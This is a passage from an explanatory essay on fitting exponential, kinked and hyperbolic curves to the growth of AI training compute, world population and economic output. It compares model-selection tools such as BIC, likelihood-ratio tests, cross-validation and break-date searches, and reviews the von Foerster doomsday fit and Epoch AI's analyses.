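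| Curve fitted to 1960–2020 | Doubling time in 2020 | Growth from 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 20 months | 8x |
| Two segments, knot in 2010 | 6 months | 1,024x |
| Smooth curve with a falling doubling time | 4.8 months | about 1,000,000x |
| True series | 6 months | 1,024x |

The smooth curve explains almost 99% of the variance, and its doubling time for 2020 is close to the true value, but its forecast is too high by a factor of about a thousand. The curve can only reproduce the fast growth after 2010 by accelerating throughout, so it keeps accelerating after 2020 and becomes infinite around the end of 2027. In the true series, the doubling time has been constant for ten years.

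The position of the knot matters here too, but a late knot is safer than an early one. If the analyst puts the knot in 2000, the later segment mixes ten years of slow growth with ten years of fast growth, and its doubling time is 9.6 months. If the analyst puts it in 2015, the later doubling time is still exactly six months.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that distinct regimes fit 54 estimates of world economic output over two million years better than a single accelerating curve. A sum of four exponentials had an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which became infinite in 2004. Some of that advantage comes from the extra parameters, and Hanson found that one of the four terms seemed only to smooth the transition to industrial growth.

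A sum of exponentials can also produce a near-kink without any sudden event. If a small part of the total grows much faster than the rest, it hardly affects the overall growth rate at first. Once it becomes the larger part, the total starts to grow at the faster rate. On a log scale, the curve is nearly straight, bends for a while and becomes nearly straight again. Two straight segments describe such a series well except near the bend.

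The economist David Roodman, who has modelled the same history with a hyperbolic curve, is open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, Roodman reports that output in 1820 was surprisingly high relative to a model fitted to the years up to 1700. The p value was about 0.1, which is only weak evidence against a smooth curve. Roodman also points out that the errors from a wrong curve tend to be correlated, which analysts can check for in both smooth and segmented fits.

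Another check is whether the doubling time keeps falling within each segment, as well as from one segment to the next, as it should if growth is accelerating smoothly. In the first artificial example, it averages 1.74 years from 2000 to 2010 and 1.23 years from 2010 to 2020. Training compute shows no such fall after the supposed break. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.3 months for models from 2010 to 2016 and 6.7 months for models from 2016 to 2022. The intervals are wide and overlap, so these estimates don't demonstrate a slowdown, but they fit a break around 2010 better than they fit steady acceleration up to 2022.

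### Evidence from outside the curve

An analyst who has a reason to expect a break at a particular date can set that date in advance instead of estimating it from the series. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, did this with economic data, allowing a change in level for the stock market crash of 1929 and a change in slope after the oil shock of 1973. Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected to treating those dates as if they had been chosen independently of the data. The objection is reasonable, because anyone who picks 1929 already knows roughly what output did afterwards. Choosing a famous event can amount to searching for a break by eye, and a break found by searching has to meet a stricter test.

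Outside evidence should also indicate what kind of break to expect. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, a tutorial for medical researchers, recommends deciding in advance, based on how the intervention works, whether it should change the level, the slope or both, and whether the effect should be delayed. Researchers who choose the model from the outcome data are more likely to mistake a chance fluctuation for an effect.

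The case for a break in training compute around 2010 begins with the use of GPUs. OpenAI said that training on them was uncommon before 2012. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010, citing the use of GPUs for machine learning in 2005, a network with 100 million parameters trained on them in 2009, and speech recognition researchers' move to deep learning between 2009 and 2012. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the slope of the compute trend.

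However, a switch to faster chips would by itself raise the level of compute once, but it would not explain why compute kept growing faster for years. OpenAI attributed the faster growth mainly to researchers using more chips in parallel and accepting the cost. The GPU counts in its data support a change of slope, since most results used one to eight GPUs between 2012 and 2014, while the large ones used 10 to 100 between 2014 and 2016.

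A single break looks less natural when there are several explanations for changes in growth. OpenAI's original post divided the history into four periods, with boundaries in 2012, 2014 and 2016, and gave a technical reason for each. One participant in the discussion of economic history warned that with too many such explanations, growth starts to look continuous again. If there is a new reason for faster growth every few years, a smooth curve may describe the result better than two lines.

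A comparison group can help, because a cause that affected only some models should leave the others on the old trend. Sevilla and colleagues found that a group of unusually large models appeared well above the existing trend after late 2015, while compute for the remaining models grew at about the same rate as before. This suggests a jump for one group rather than faster growth for all. Rough cost estimates, including $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, support the idea that some companies had started to spend much more. But the researchers first picked out the large models by eye and then set a threshold to match, so the grouping came from the compute data.

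Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) separated reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, from other models. This division is cleaner because an analyst can usually classify a model without knowing its score. On three of four measures of capability, separate lines for the two groups predicted later results best. The fit had a jump for reasoning models and a trend two to three times as fast. Several smooth curves predicted nearly as well, however. Developers also changed their training methods and the amount of compute used to answer questions within the same few months, so the split cannot show which change was responsible.

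Starting from a fitted break and looking for its cause is harder. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* does this for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research group METR. The fitted break fell in February or March 2024. The leading candidate was chain of thought, the step-by-step working of reasoning models, but the first model with it built in came out that September, and several models without it were already on the faster trend. The post still favoured chain of thought because the alternatives seemed worse. The break date was also uncertain. Refitting the lines to random subsets of the data put 90% of the dates between January 2023 and May 2024, a period with many other possible causes.

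Epoch AI's explanation for the slower growth of frontier models after about 2018 has the same weakness. Epoch AI suggests that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the available hardware, so developers could scale up quickly until training runs reached about 10²² FLOP. Larger runs needed dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, and the 80% interval for the break date, from October 2016 to August 2019, is wide enough to fit many others. Analysts could test the explanation without fitting another curve to training compute, by checking whether developers moved from small, shared GPU clusters to large dedicated ones at about the time the trend slowed.

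## Hyperbolic and double-exponential growth

A kinked exponential lets the growth rate change once. If growth has been speeding up throughout the period, a curve with a steadily shrinking doubling time may fit better. Analysts call such growth superexponential and usually model it with a hyperbola or a double exponential. Each has three free parameters, one more than a straight line on the log scale. Both bend upwards on that scale, but only the hyperbola becomes infinite at a finite date.

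### The hyperbola

A hyperbola has the form

C(t) = A/(t_c − t)^k,

where t_c is the date at which the curve becomes infinite, k controls how steeply it rises and A sets its height. Taking logarithms gives

ln C(t) = ln A − k ln(t_c − t).

The slope of this curve is the growth rate, k/(t_c − t). The instantaneous doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate:

T(t) = ln 2 × (t_c − t)/k.

The doubling time of a hyperbola falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero at t_c. The artificial series with a doubling time of (2040 − t)/20 years is a hyperbola with t_c = 2040 and k = 13.9. Two straight segments forecast it badly.

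The next doubling takes less time than T because growth keeps speeding up. When k = 1, it takes half the time left before t_c, the date at which the curve becomes infinite. A quantity 40 years from t_c doubles in 20 years, then in 10, then in 5, and doubles infinitely many times before t_c.

Feedback can produce this kind of growth. Suppose the growth rate rises as a power of the level:

(1/C) dC/dt = aC^b.

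With b = 0, the growth rate is constant and the curve is a simple exponential. With b above zero, dividing both sides by C^b and integrating gives

C^(−b) = ab(t_c − t),

which is a hyperbola with k = 1/b. If the growth rate is r₀ at date t₀, the infinite date is

t_c = t₀ + 1/(b r₀).

For a quantity now growing 2% a year, t_c is 50 years away if b = 1 and 100 years away if b = 0.5. Weaker feedback (a smaller b) delays the date at which the curve reaches infinity, but that date is still finite for any b above zero.

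### The double exponential

In a double exponential the growth rate itself grows exponentially, as r₀e^(ct), with t counted from the start of the series. Adding up the growth over time gives

ln C(t) = ln C₀ + (r₀/c)(e^(ct) − 1).

In double-exponential growth, the doubling time is (ln 2/r₀)e^(−ct), so it halves every ln 2/c years. It might fall from four years to two, then one, then six months, but it never reaches zero. The inventor Ray Kurzweil described the falling price of computing with this kind of curve.

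Double-exponential growth also involves feedback, but weaker feedback than hyperbolic growth. Eliminating t from the equations gives a growth rate of r₀ + c ln(C/C₀), so each tenfold increase in the level adds the same amount to the growth rate, whereas on a hyperbola it multiplies the growth rate by 10^b.

Plotting the doubling time against the date can in principle distinguish a hyperbola from a double exponential. The doubling time follows a straight line for a hyperbola, while its logarithm follows a straight line for a double exponential. In practice the two curves can be very hard to tell apart, as can two hyperbolas that reach infinity at different dates. The table below compares the artificial hyperbola with a second hyperbola that has the same values in 1960 and 2020, and with a double exponential that has the same values in 1960, 1990 and 2020.

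| Curve | Doubling time in 2020 | Growth from 2020 to 2030 | Growth from 2020 to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, t_c = 2040 | 1.0 years | 15,000x | infinite |
| Hyperbola, t_c = 2060 | 1.3 years | 420x | about 2 million x |
| Double exponential | 1.2 years | 670x | about 2 million x |

From 1960 to 2020, the second hyperbola stays within a factor of about three of the first, and the double exponential stays within a factor of about 1.5 of it. Given the scatter among frontier models, even a hundred data points would barely distinguish these curves, but their ten-year forecasts differ by a factor of more than 30.

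### Fitting the curves

Ordinary regression cannot find all three parameters at once, so analysts use nonlinear least squares on the logarithms. For the hyperbola, a computer searches for the A, k and t_c that minimise

Σ[yᵢ − log₁₀ A + k log₁₀(t_c − tᵢ)]².

Taking logs first stops the few largest values from dominating the fit. For any fixed t_c, the logged curve is a straight line in log(t_c − t), so an analyst can try different values of t_c, the date at which the curve goes to infinity, in the same way as break points. The same method works for the double exponential, with c fixed at each step and e^(ct) as the variable.

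The search for a hyperbola's t_c sometimes fails. The value must come after the last data point, and if the data hardly bend, the best fit can put it far in the future. When Epoch AI fitted hyperbolas to bootstrap resamples of its training-compute data, a few fits did not converge within the allowed number of steps. Epoch discarded them, which made little difference because they were fewer than 0.5% of the total.

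A fit that does settle may still say little about t_c. At the middle date of the data, m, the log curve has slope s = k/(t_c − m) and curvature q = k/(t_c − m)². Dividing one by the other gives

t_c − m = s/q.

The distance to the infinite date, t_c, therefore depends on the curvature, which is much harder to estimate than the slope. Suppose the best estimate puts t_c 30 years after the middle of the data, but the true curvature could be between half and one and a half times its estimate. Then t_c could be between 20 and 60 years after the middle. If the interval for the curvature includes zero, t_c has no upper limit, because a hyperbola approaches a simple exponential as t_c goes to infinity.

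### Rough arithmetic for training compute

Published doubling times are enough for a rough estimate of t_c for training compute, though this is no substitute for a fit. The estimate comes from plotting each average doubling time at the midpoint of its period, drawing a line through two of these points and extending it to a doubling time of zero. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, an essay on economic history, used the same idea to estimate when the world economy would become infinite.

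The starting point is the doubling time of 21.3 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for 1952 to 2010, placed at 1981. Their main estimate for 2010 to 2022 is 5.7 months, placed at 2016. The doubling time falls by 15.6 months in 35 years, or 0.45 months per year. At that rate the remaining 5.7 months would disappear in another 12.8 years, which puts t_c near 2029. Replacing the second point with a later estimate gives different dates:

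| Second doubling time | Models in the sample | Midpoint | t_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 months, 2010 to 2022 | 72 models, leaving out the unusually large ones | 2016 | 2029 |
| 5.9 months, 2010 to 2024 | Epoch AI's notable models | 2017 | 2031 |
| 5.8 months, 2018 to 2024 | Epoch AI's frontier models | 2021 | 2036 |

The samples differ, so some of the change in t_c could come from comparing different kinds of model. But the three recent doubling times are almost identical, and t_c still moves by seven years because the midpoint gets later while the doubling time barely changes. If growth were hyperbolic, later periods would have shorter doubling times and t_c would stay constant.

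The uncertainty in a single doubling time matters even more. Sevilla and colleagues give an interval of 4.3 to 9.0 months around their 5.7-month estimate, and the two ends give t_c values of 2025 and 2042. Placing each doubling time at the midpoint of its period adds a smaller error. Because growth accelerates within each period, the average doubling time belongs somewhat later than the midpoint, especially in the 58-year period. Correcting for this moves the first estimate from 2029 to 2028.

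The line to 2029 also implies a doubling time of three months for 2022 and less than one month for the end of 2026. Sevilla and colleagues' own estimate for 2016 to 2022 was 6.7 months, and Epoch AI's fit to notable models up to 2025 gave 5.4 months. A line drawn through the average doubling times before and after a break to faster growth will always slope down to zero, whether or not the doubling time is still falling.

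### World population and 13 November 2026

The best-known test of a hyperbola comes from demography. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* that dated the end of the world to Friday, 13 November 2026. They argued that people who communicate can cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster instead of reaching its limits sooner. They derived the feedback equation above from this argument and fitted it by least squares to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958.

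The fit gave k = 0.990 ± 0.009 and t_c = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years. The typical estimate lay about 7% from the curve, which is close for three parameters and two thousand years of history. The 0.87 of a year corresponds to mid-November, but the exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The error of ±5.5 years is too large to identify a particular day.

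Von Foerster and colleagues got a range as narrow as five and a half years because their series ran so close to the supposed infinity. In 1960 only 67 of the original 2,027 years remained, so the curve had already bent a great deal. They estimated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each error being between about an eighth and a quarter of the time then remaining. The range also depends on the data and on how close a fit the analyst demands. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, gives t_c = 2100 and k = 1.17 as another reasonably good fit by eye.

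The curve stayed close to the actual population for some decades after publication. The next table compares its values with the population figures in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993).

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Curve (billions) | Actual growth per year over the next decade | Curve's growth per year over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.52 | 2.43 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
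| 1960 | 3.02 | 2.79 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1970 | 3.69 | 3.28 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 3.97 | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 1990 | 5.33 | 5.03 | – | – |

At first population grew faster than the formula required. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 paper "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead in 1994. But Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968, and it has since halved. By the late 1970s it was below the rate the formula required. Population itself took about 20 years longer to fall below the curve, because it had built up a lead of more than 10%. Anyone who checked only the population level would have thought the formula was working long after the acceleration had stopped.

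After that, the gap between the formula and the actual population widened quickly. According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), the formula had population doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. It gives about 96 billion people for the start of 2025, when there were about eight billion.

The episode is good evidence that a hyperbola can fit a long history well and still predict the future poorly. The curve held for less than one further doubling of population, and it failed well before its predictions became absurd. When growth peaked in 1968, the curve predicted about three billion people and growth of 1.7% a year, both below the real figures. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a hyperbola will hold until it reaches an obvious physical limit.

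The failure doesn't show that the earlier acceleration was an illusion, or that every quantity that has grown hyperbolically will slow down. Von Foerster also didn't expect the population to become infinite. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper as an argument that society would develop some way of regulating its population.

### Reasons to expect acceleration

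A hyperbola is easier to take seriously if there is a reason for the feedback. Kremer supplied one from economics. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so if each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology improves at a rate proportional to population:

(1/A) dA/dt = gp,

where A is now the level of technology, p is population and g is research productivity per person. Kremer also assumed, following Malthus, that better technology leads to more people until income per person returns to subsistence level. With a fixed amount of land, and output proportional to Ap^α, that makes population proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). The growth rate of population is then

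(1/p) dp/dt = gp/(1 − α),

which is the feedback equation with b = 1.

Kremer tested this on 37 periods since one million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher (standard error 0.03), and the intercept was close to zero, as the model requires. Von Foerster's curve implies about 0.53, but the two estimates are not fully independent because the studies cover much of the same history. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other before 1500, a test that doesn't depend on the shape of the world population series. Those with more land, and so presumably larger initial populations, had faster growth in technology and population.

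The data determined the exponent less well. Kremer's four estimates of b ranged from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1960, and he called the likelihood function "fairly flat". Starting from growth of 2% a year in 1960, the curve would reach infinity in 2015 with the lowest estimate and in 1995 with the highest.

The model can also explain why the acceleration stopped. If population responds slowly to better technology, income gradually rises, and above some income level people have fewer children as they get richer. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that if ideas get harder to find, steady growth needs an exponentially growing population, and superexponential growth needs extra output to produce extra people. On this view, the feedback loop that drove the historical acceleration broke when birth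 rates fell. Someone who fits a hyperbola to another quantity should be able to identify the feedback loop behind its growth and say whether it still operates.

World output may be a better measure than population, because it kept growing after birth rates fell. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) found that output rose roughly as the square of population up to 1973. If population follows a hyperbola with k = 1, output should follow one with k = 2. Roodman estimated b at about 0.55 for output since 10,000 BCE, which gives a similar k of 1.8.

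Roodman argues that accelerating growth follows naturally from standard economic models once technology responds to investment. In one example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches four. In the next generation, investment is four times as large and raises each input from two units to six, which multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth stays steady only if something outside this feedback between output and investment fixes the growth rate of technology or labour, as in the older models.

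Unlike the earlier fits, Roodman's model includes random shocks that affect all later growth. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 years either way. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026), a later version of the work, keeps the same median. The interval describes uncertainty about the median, so the date in any one simulated future could fall outside it. The interval also depends on the model having the right form.

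Simulations from 10,000 BCE show how much chance alone can move t_c. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 1527, but one of 20 simulated runs became infinite by 3000 BCE and others had not done so by 5000 CE. The model also fits the last two centuries less well than the earlier record. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions from earlier data, and all four values since 1990 were low relative to its predictions. Roodman treats the infinity as a sign of instability, and expects that something the model leaves out, such as delays in adopting inventions or the depletion of natural resources, would come to dominate before output became infinite.

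### Growth modes and doubtful data

The main alternative is a sequence of exponential modes, such as Hanson's sum of four exponentials. A second version of that model used three exponentials and allowed sharp or gradual transitions between them. Its average error was 1.7%, and its doubling times were 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. The best-fitting hyperbola for Hanson's data became infinite at a t_c of 2004, 43 years before Roodman's median t_c. The differences between Hanson's and Roodman's data and assumptions about errors were enough on their own to move t_c by decades.

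Hanson also tested the modes by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode version predicted only 22-fold. Its estimate of the new doubling time was almost exactly right, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3, but it placed the transition to industrial growth in 2060 instead of 2020. As with t_c, the data determined a growth rate much better than a date.

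A sequence of exponential growth modes can also imply very fast future growth. Hanson calculated that if the next transition were as large as the previous ones, the economy would end up doubling every one to three weeks. That extrapolation depends on two or three past transitions, so it is at least as fragile as the date at which a fitted hyperbola reaches infinity.

Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* that the early data can't support a hyperbola. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Even taken at face value, the figures up to 1700 gave a b of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero (simple exponential growth) but excludes one, the value in Kremer's basic model. Garfinkel thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at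 least as well as a hyperbola does.

Kremer had anticipated some of this. He got similar results from three other sets of population estimates. Random errors in the figures also tend to hide the relationship, because underestimating the population at one date makes the growth that follows look too fast. But the different sets are hardly independent if their early figures are all guesses.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Garfinkel with a check on the ancient data. If population grew fivefold from AD 1 to 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have produced 13,000-fold growth, far more than anyone believes. Growth must therefore have been slower before AD 1. Christiano conceded that the argument depends heavily on the growth assumed after AD 1. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is plausible,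 and the evidence of acceleration disappears.

Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration, partly because three exponentials need more parameters and, in Christiano's view, fit the years after 1500 badly. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries needn't look like a sum of exponentials, and that the figures for those years are also rough. Nobody in the exchange disputed that growth sped up enormously after 1500. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* accepts the speed-up but leaves open whether it came from continuous acceleration or a new mode. The figures that could settle this are mostly the early ones, and a twofold error in them is enough to change the answer.

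## Testing one curve against another

A curve with more free parameters almost always passes closer to the data, because it can follow chance scatter as well as the trend. For example, a kinked exponential can never fit worse than a straight line, since it becomes a straight line when its change of slope is zero. Analysts therefore can't choose a curve by closeness of fit alone. They need a score that penalizes extra parameters, or a check against data not used in the fit.

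### Likelihood ratios, BIC and cross-validation

The likelihood L of a fitted curve measures how probable the observed data would be if the curve and its estimated scatter were correct. When one curve is a special case of another, the likelihood-ratio statistic compares them:

LR = 2(ln L_complex − ln L_simple).

If the errors are normally distributed with constant variance, the likelihood-ratio statistic LR equals n ln(RSS_simple/RSS_complex), where n is the number of data points and RSS is the sum of squared residuals. If the simpler curve is true, LR usually follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. A single useless parameter then raises LR by 1 on average, and by more than 3.84 only 5% of the time.

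The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) adds a fixed charge for each of a curve's k parameters:

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n.

A lower BIC is better. An extra parameter adds a penalty of ln n, which is 5.8 for 333 models and 4.5 for 91, and it lowers the BIC only if LR rises by more than that. With more than 46 data points, this is a stricter standard than the 5% test.

A difference in BIC also translates into odds. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, explain that it approximates twice the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds between two models. If the two curves seemed equally likely beforehand, then

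odds ≈ e^(difference in BIC/2).

A difference of 2.7 means odds of about 4 to 1, a difference of 10 about 150 to 1, and a difference of 38 about 10⁸ to 1. Kass and Raftery regard anything below 2 as hardly worth mentioning and anything above 10 as very strong evidence. They also warn that the approximation is rough even in large samples, and that the analyst has to choose n carefully, because it should count only the data points that contribute information. The odds compare only the two curves being tested, so they can favour one by a million to one even if both are wrong.

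Cross-validation tests predictions directly. In the ten-fold version, the analyst divides the data into ten groups, fits the curve to nine of them, measures the squared errors on the tenth, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. A curve that has followed chance scatter will predict the left-out points poorly, so the analyst doesn't need to count parameters. But the result depends on how the analyst forms the groups. If the groups are random, the fit includes models from the same months as each left-out model, so the test measures how well the curve fills gaps. Forecasting is harder, and to test it the analyst has to leave out the latest years.

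### When the break date comes from a search

The chi-squared test works when the analyst fixed the break date in advance. If the analyst instead tries every date and reports the best one, the reported LR statistic is the largest of many and will tend to be large even if growth never changed. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 40% of the time. Tests for neighbouring break dates share nearly all their data, so a correction that treated them as independent would be too severe.

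The standard theory fails here because a series with no break has no true break date to estimate. Robert Davies analysed this kind of problem in 1987, and in 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how the largest statistic behaves across a range of possible break dates (Casini and Perron 2018, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*). The corrected thresholds are much higher. For a change in one coefficient, Hansen's econometrics lectures *Structural Breaks* (2012) give a 1% threshold of 12.16, compared with 6.63 for a date fixed in advance. The higher threshold assumes that the search leaves out the first and last 15% of the data, where a handful of points can produce a spurious break.

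Small samples need a further correction. Hansen tested a forecasting model for US GDP with seven coefficients, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, and got a statistic of 27. The ordinary chi-squared test would give a p-value of about 0.0003. Andrews's distribution raises it to 0.008, and a bootstrap raises it to 0.106, which is no longer significant. The bootstrap works as follows:

1. Keep the explanatory variables as they are, and generate artificial outcomes that contain no break, with errors about as large as the real residuals.
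2. Search the artificial series for its best break, exactly as in the real data.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose best break is at least as strong as the real one.

The same method would suit training compute, with artificial models scattered around a single straight line at the real publication dates. It would also avoid a problem with Andrews's thresholds, which assume that the explanatory variables have no trend. In a compute regression the only explanatory variable is time, which is a trend. The method requires independent errors. *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility* (Doornik, 2022) proposes a practical test for a kinked trend, which changes slope without a jump.

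Doornik's test builds on work by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, who in 1998 extended break tests to several breaks. A test for one break can miss two that partly cancel, such as a speed-up followed by a slowdown. Training compute since the 1950s may have that pattern, with growth speeding up in about 2010 and slowing at the frontier in about 2018. Casini and Perron recommend first testing for any number of breaks up to a limit (five is usually enough), then testing whether each additional break improves the fit. In simulations, this method counted breaks more accurately than information criteria such as BIC.

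Lai and Xing point out that the derivation of BIC assumes a smooth likelihood, which change-point models lack. Siegmund makes the same point in *Model Selection in Change-Point Like Problems via a Modified Bayes Information Criterion*. Moving a break past a data point transfers that point from one line to the other. If there is a jump between the lines, the fit changes abruptly. If the lines meet at the break, they are almost equal nearby, so the fit hardly changes.

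AIC, a relative of BIC, is designed for accurate prediction and normally adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter. In *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025) found that the penalty for a break date should be 6 if the curve jumps there, but only the usual 2 if it has a kink. When they applied this to new COVID-19 infections in the UK, some of the jumps in an earlier analysis became kinks. Their result doesn't carry over directly to BIC, but it suggests that using the same penalty for both kinds of break is wrong.

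### Epoch AI's comparison of four curves

In 2024 Epoch AI compared four curves on its dataset of 333 notable models published between 2010 and May 2024: a simple exponential, a kinked exponential, a discontinuous exponential and a hyperbola. For the two curves with a break, Epoch chose the break date that gave the lowest BIC while leaving at least ten models on each side. It then repeated the whole procedure on 1,000 bootstrap samples.

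| Curve, notable models | BIC | Odds against it, compared with the simple exponential | Cross-validation error | Bootstrap samples in which it beat the simple exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 1351.9 | – | 3.27 | – |
| Kinked exponential | 1358.1 | 23 to 1 | 3.27 | 42% |
| Discontinuous exponential | 1361.3 | 110 to 1 | 3.28 | 46% |
| Hyperbola | 1354.5 | 4 to 1 | 3.24 | 24% |

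The simple exponential has the lowest BIC, and the hyperbola has the lowest cross-validation error, by about 1%. Epoch AI concluded that no curve was reliably better than the simple exponential, but couldn't rule out an acceleration. Forecasts still depend heavily on the choice of curve, since five years of growth would be about 1,200x at the simple exponential's 4.1x per year and about 5,300x at the kinked exponential's 5.6x.

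The odds of 23 to 1 against the kink also depend on how many parameters Epoch AI counted. A kink adds two, the change of slope and the break date, but Epoch AI's BIC scores and p-values are consistent with each other only if it counted three. It also seems to have counted four rather than three for the discontinuous case. With two parameters, the kink's BIC is only 0.4 above the simple exponential's, and the odds are nearly even. The extra parameter is defensible as a penalty for searching for the break date, but by Nakajima and Ninomiya's reasoning it suits a jump better than a kink.

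The likelihood ratio test also leaves the question open. The statistic for the kink is 11.2, which would give a p-value below 0.001 if Epoch AI had fixed the break date in advance. Because Epoch AI searched for the date, Hansen's critical value of 12.16 is a better guide, though a rough one, and the statistic falls just short of it.

The bootstrap percentages, 42% and 46%, probably overstate the support for a break. On the real data, the discontinuous exponential's BIC is 9.5 worse than the simple exponential's. The bootstrap interval for this difference runs from 13.1 better to 9.0 worse, so it doesn't include the real result. The likely reason is that bootstrap samples contain some models several times. A flexible curve can bend towards the repeated points, and BIC counts every repeat as new evidence.

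### A slowdown among the largest models

Epoch AI found a much clearer change among frontier models, which it defines as those in the top ten by training compute when they were released. It fitted the curves with and without the outliers AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

| Curve, frontier models | BIC | Cross-validation error | Recent growth per year | BIC without AlphaGo | Cross-validation error without AlphaGo | Recent growth without AlphaGo |
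|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 239.3 | 0.74 | 5.3x | 222.4 | 0.53 | 5.3x |
| Kinked exponential | 201.4 | 0.63 | 3.3x | 201.5 | 0.51 | 4.2x |
| Discontinuous exponential | 195.1 | 0.60 | 4.4x | 203.2 | 0.54 | 4.8x |
| Hyperbola | 276.1 | 1.02 | – | 261.6 | 0.76 | – |

With all the models included, the kinked exponential's BIC is 38 lower than the simple exponential's. If the assumptions behind BIC held, the odds in favour of a slowdown would be about 10⁸ to 1. Both curves with a break beat the simple exponential in every bootstrap sample, and both put the break in the first half of 2018.

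Which kind of break fits best depends on whether the sample of about 90 models includes the two AlphaGo systems. The odds favour a jump over a kink by 23 to 1 with them, and a kink over a jump by a little over 2 to 1 without them. Epoch AI had a substantive reason to leave them out, since most of their training compute went on simulating games to generate data, but it also knew how much they affected the result. The slowdown doesn't depend on this choice, although the odds for it fall from 10⁸ to 1 down to about 35,000 to 1.

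Cross-validation gives weaker support for the kink. The BIC scores imply that adding it reduced the squared error within the sample by about 43%, but the cross-validation error fell by only 15%. Without AlphaGo, the reductions are about 30% and 4%. So a kinked line fits the known frontier models much better than a straight line does, but predicts left-out models only slightly better.

BIC and cross-validation give opposite results for Google DeepMind's largest models. The discontinuous exponential has a BIC 34 lower than the simple exponential, which means odds of about 20 million to 1 in its favor, but its cross-validation error is higher (1.50 against 1.37). Epoch AI kept the simple exponential and reported growth of 4.9x per year.

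*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had already found the slowdown. It used Epoch AI's database but kept only models with at least 10% of the previous record-holder's compute. Growth slowed after about 2017, and a kinked line had a BIC 32 lower than a straight one, which gives odds of about nine million to 1 in favor of the kink. The similar answer from a different selection rule is reassuring, but the underlying compute estimates were largely the same, so this is not an independent replication. Lohn's rule is also more sensitive to outliers, because a single extreme record raises the threshold for every later model, whereas in a running top ten it takes up one place.

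Lohn also pointed out that the time between OpenAI's GPT models had roughly doubled each time, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. This is much weaker evidence, because a longer wait followed by a larger step can leave the annual growth rate unchanged.

### What the choice of sample does

Epoch AI's growth rates for different samples from the same database vary more than the uncertainty in any one of them.

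| Sample | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | Doubling time (months) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models, older definition | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7x (3.4x to 4.0x) | 6.4 | 690x |
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x (3.7x to 4.6x) | 5.9 | 1,200x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x) | 5.0 | 4,200x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x (7.4x to 12.2x) | 3.7 | 77,000x |

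The first and third rows both estimate growth among the largest models. Under the older definition, a model counted as large if the logarithm of its compute was more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for a two-year window. Epoch AI chose that threshold because it matched the researchers' intuition about which models were at the frontier. Adding many small models to the database lowers the mean and changes which models count as large. The running top ten avoids this problem, but switching to it raised the estimated growth rate from 3.7x to 5.3x on the same data.

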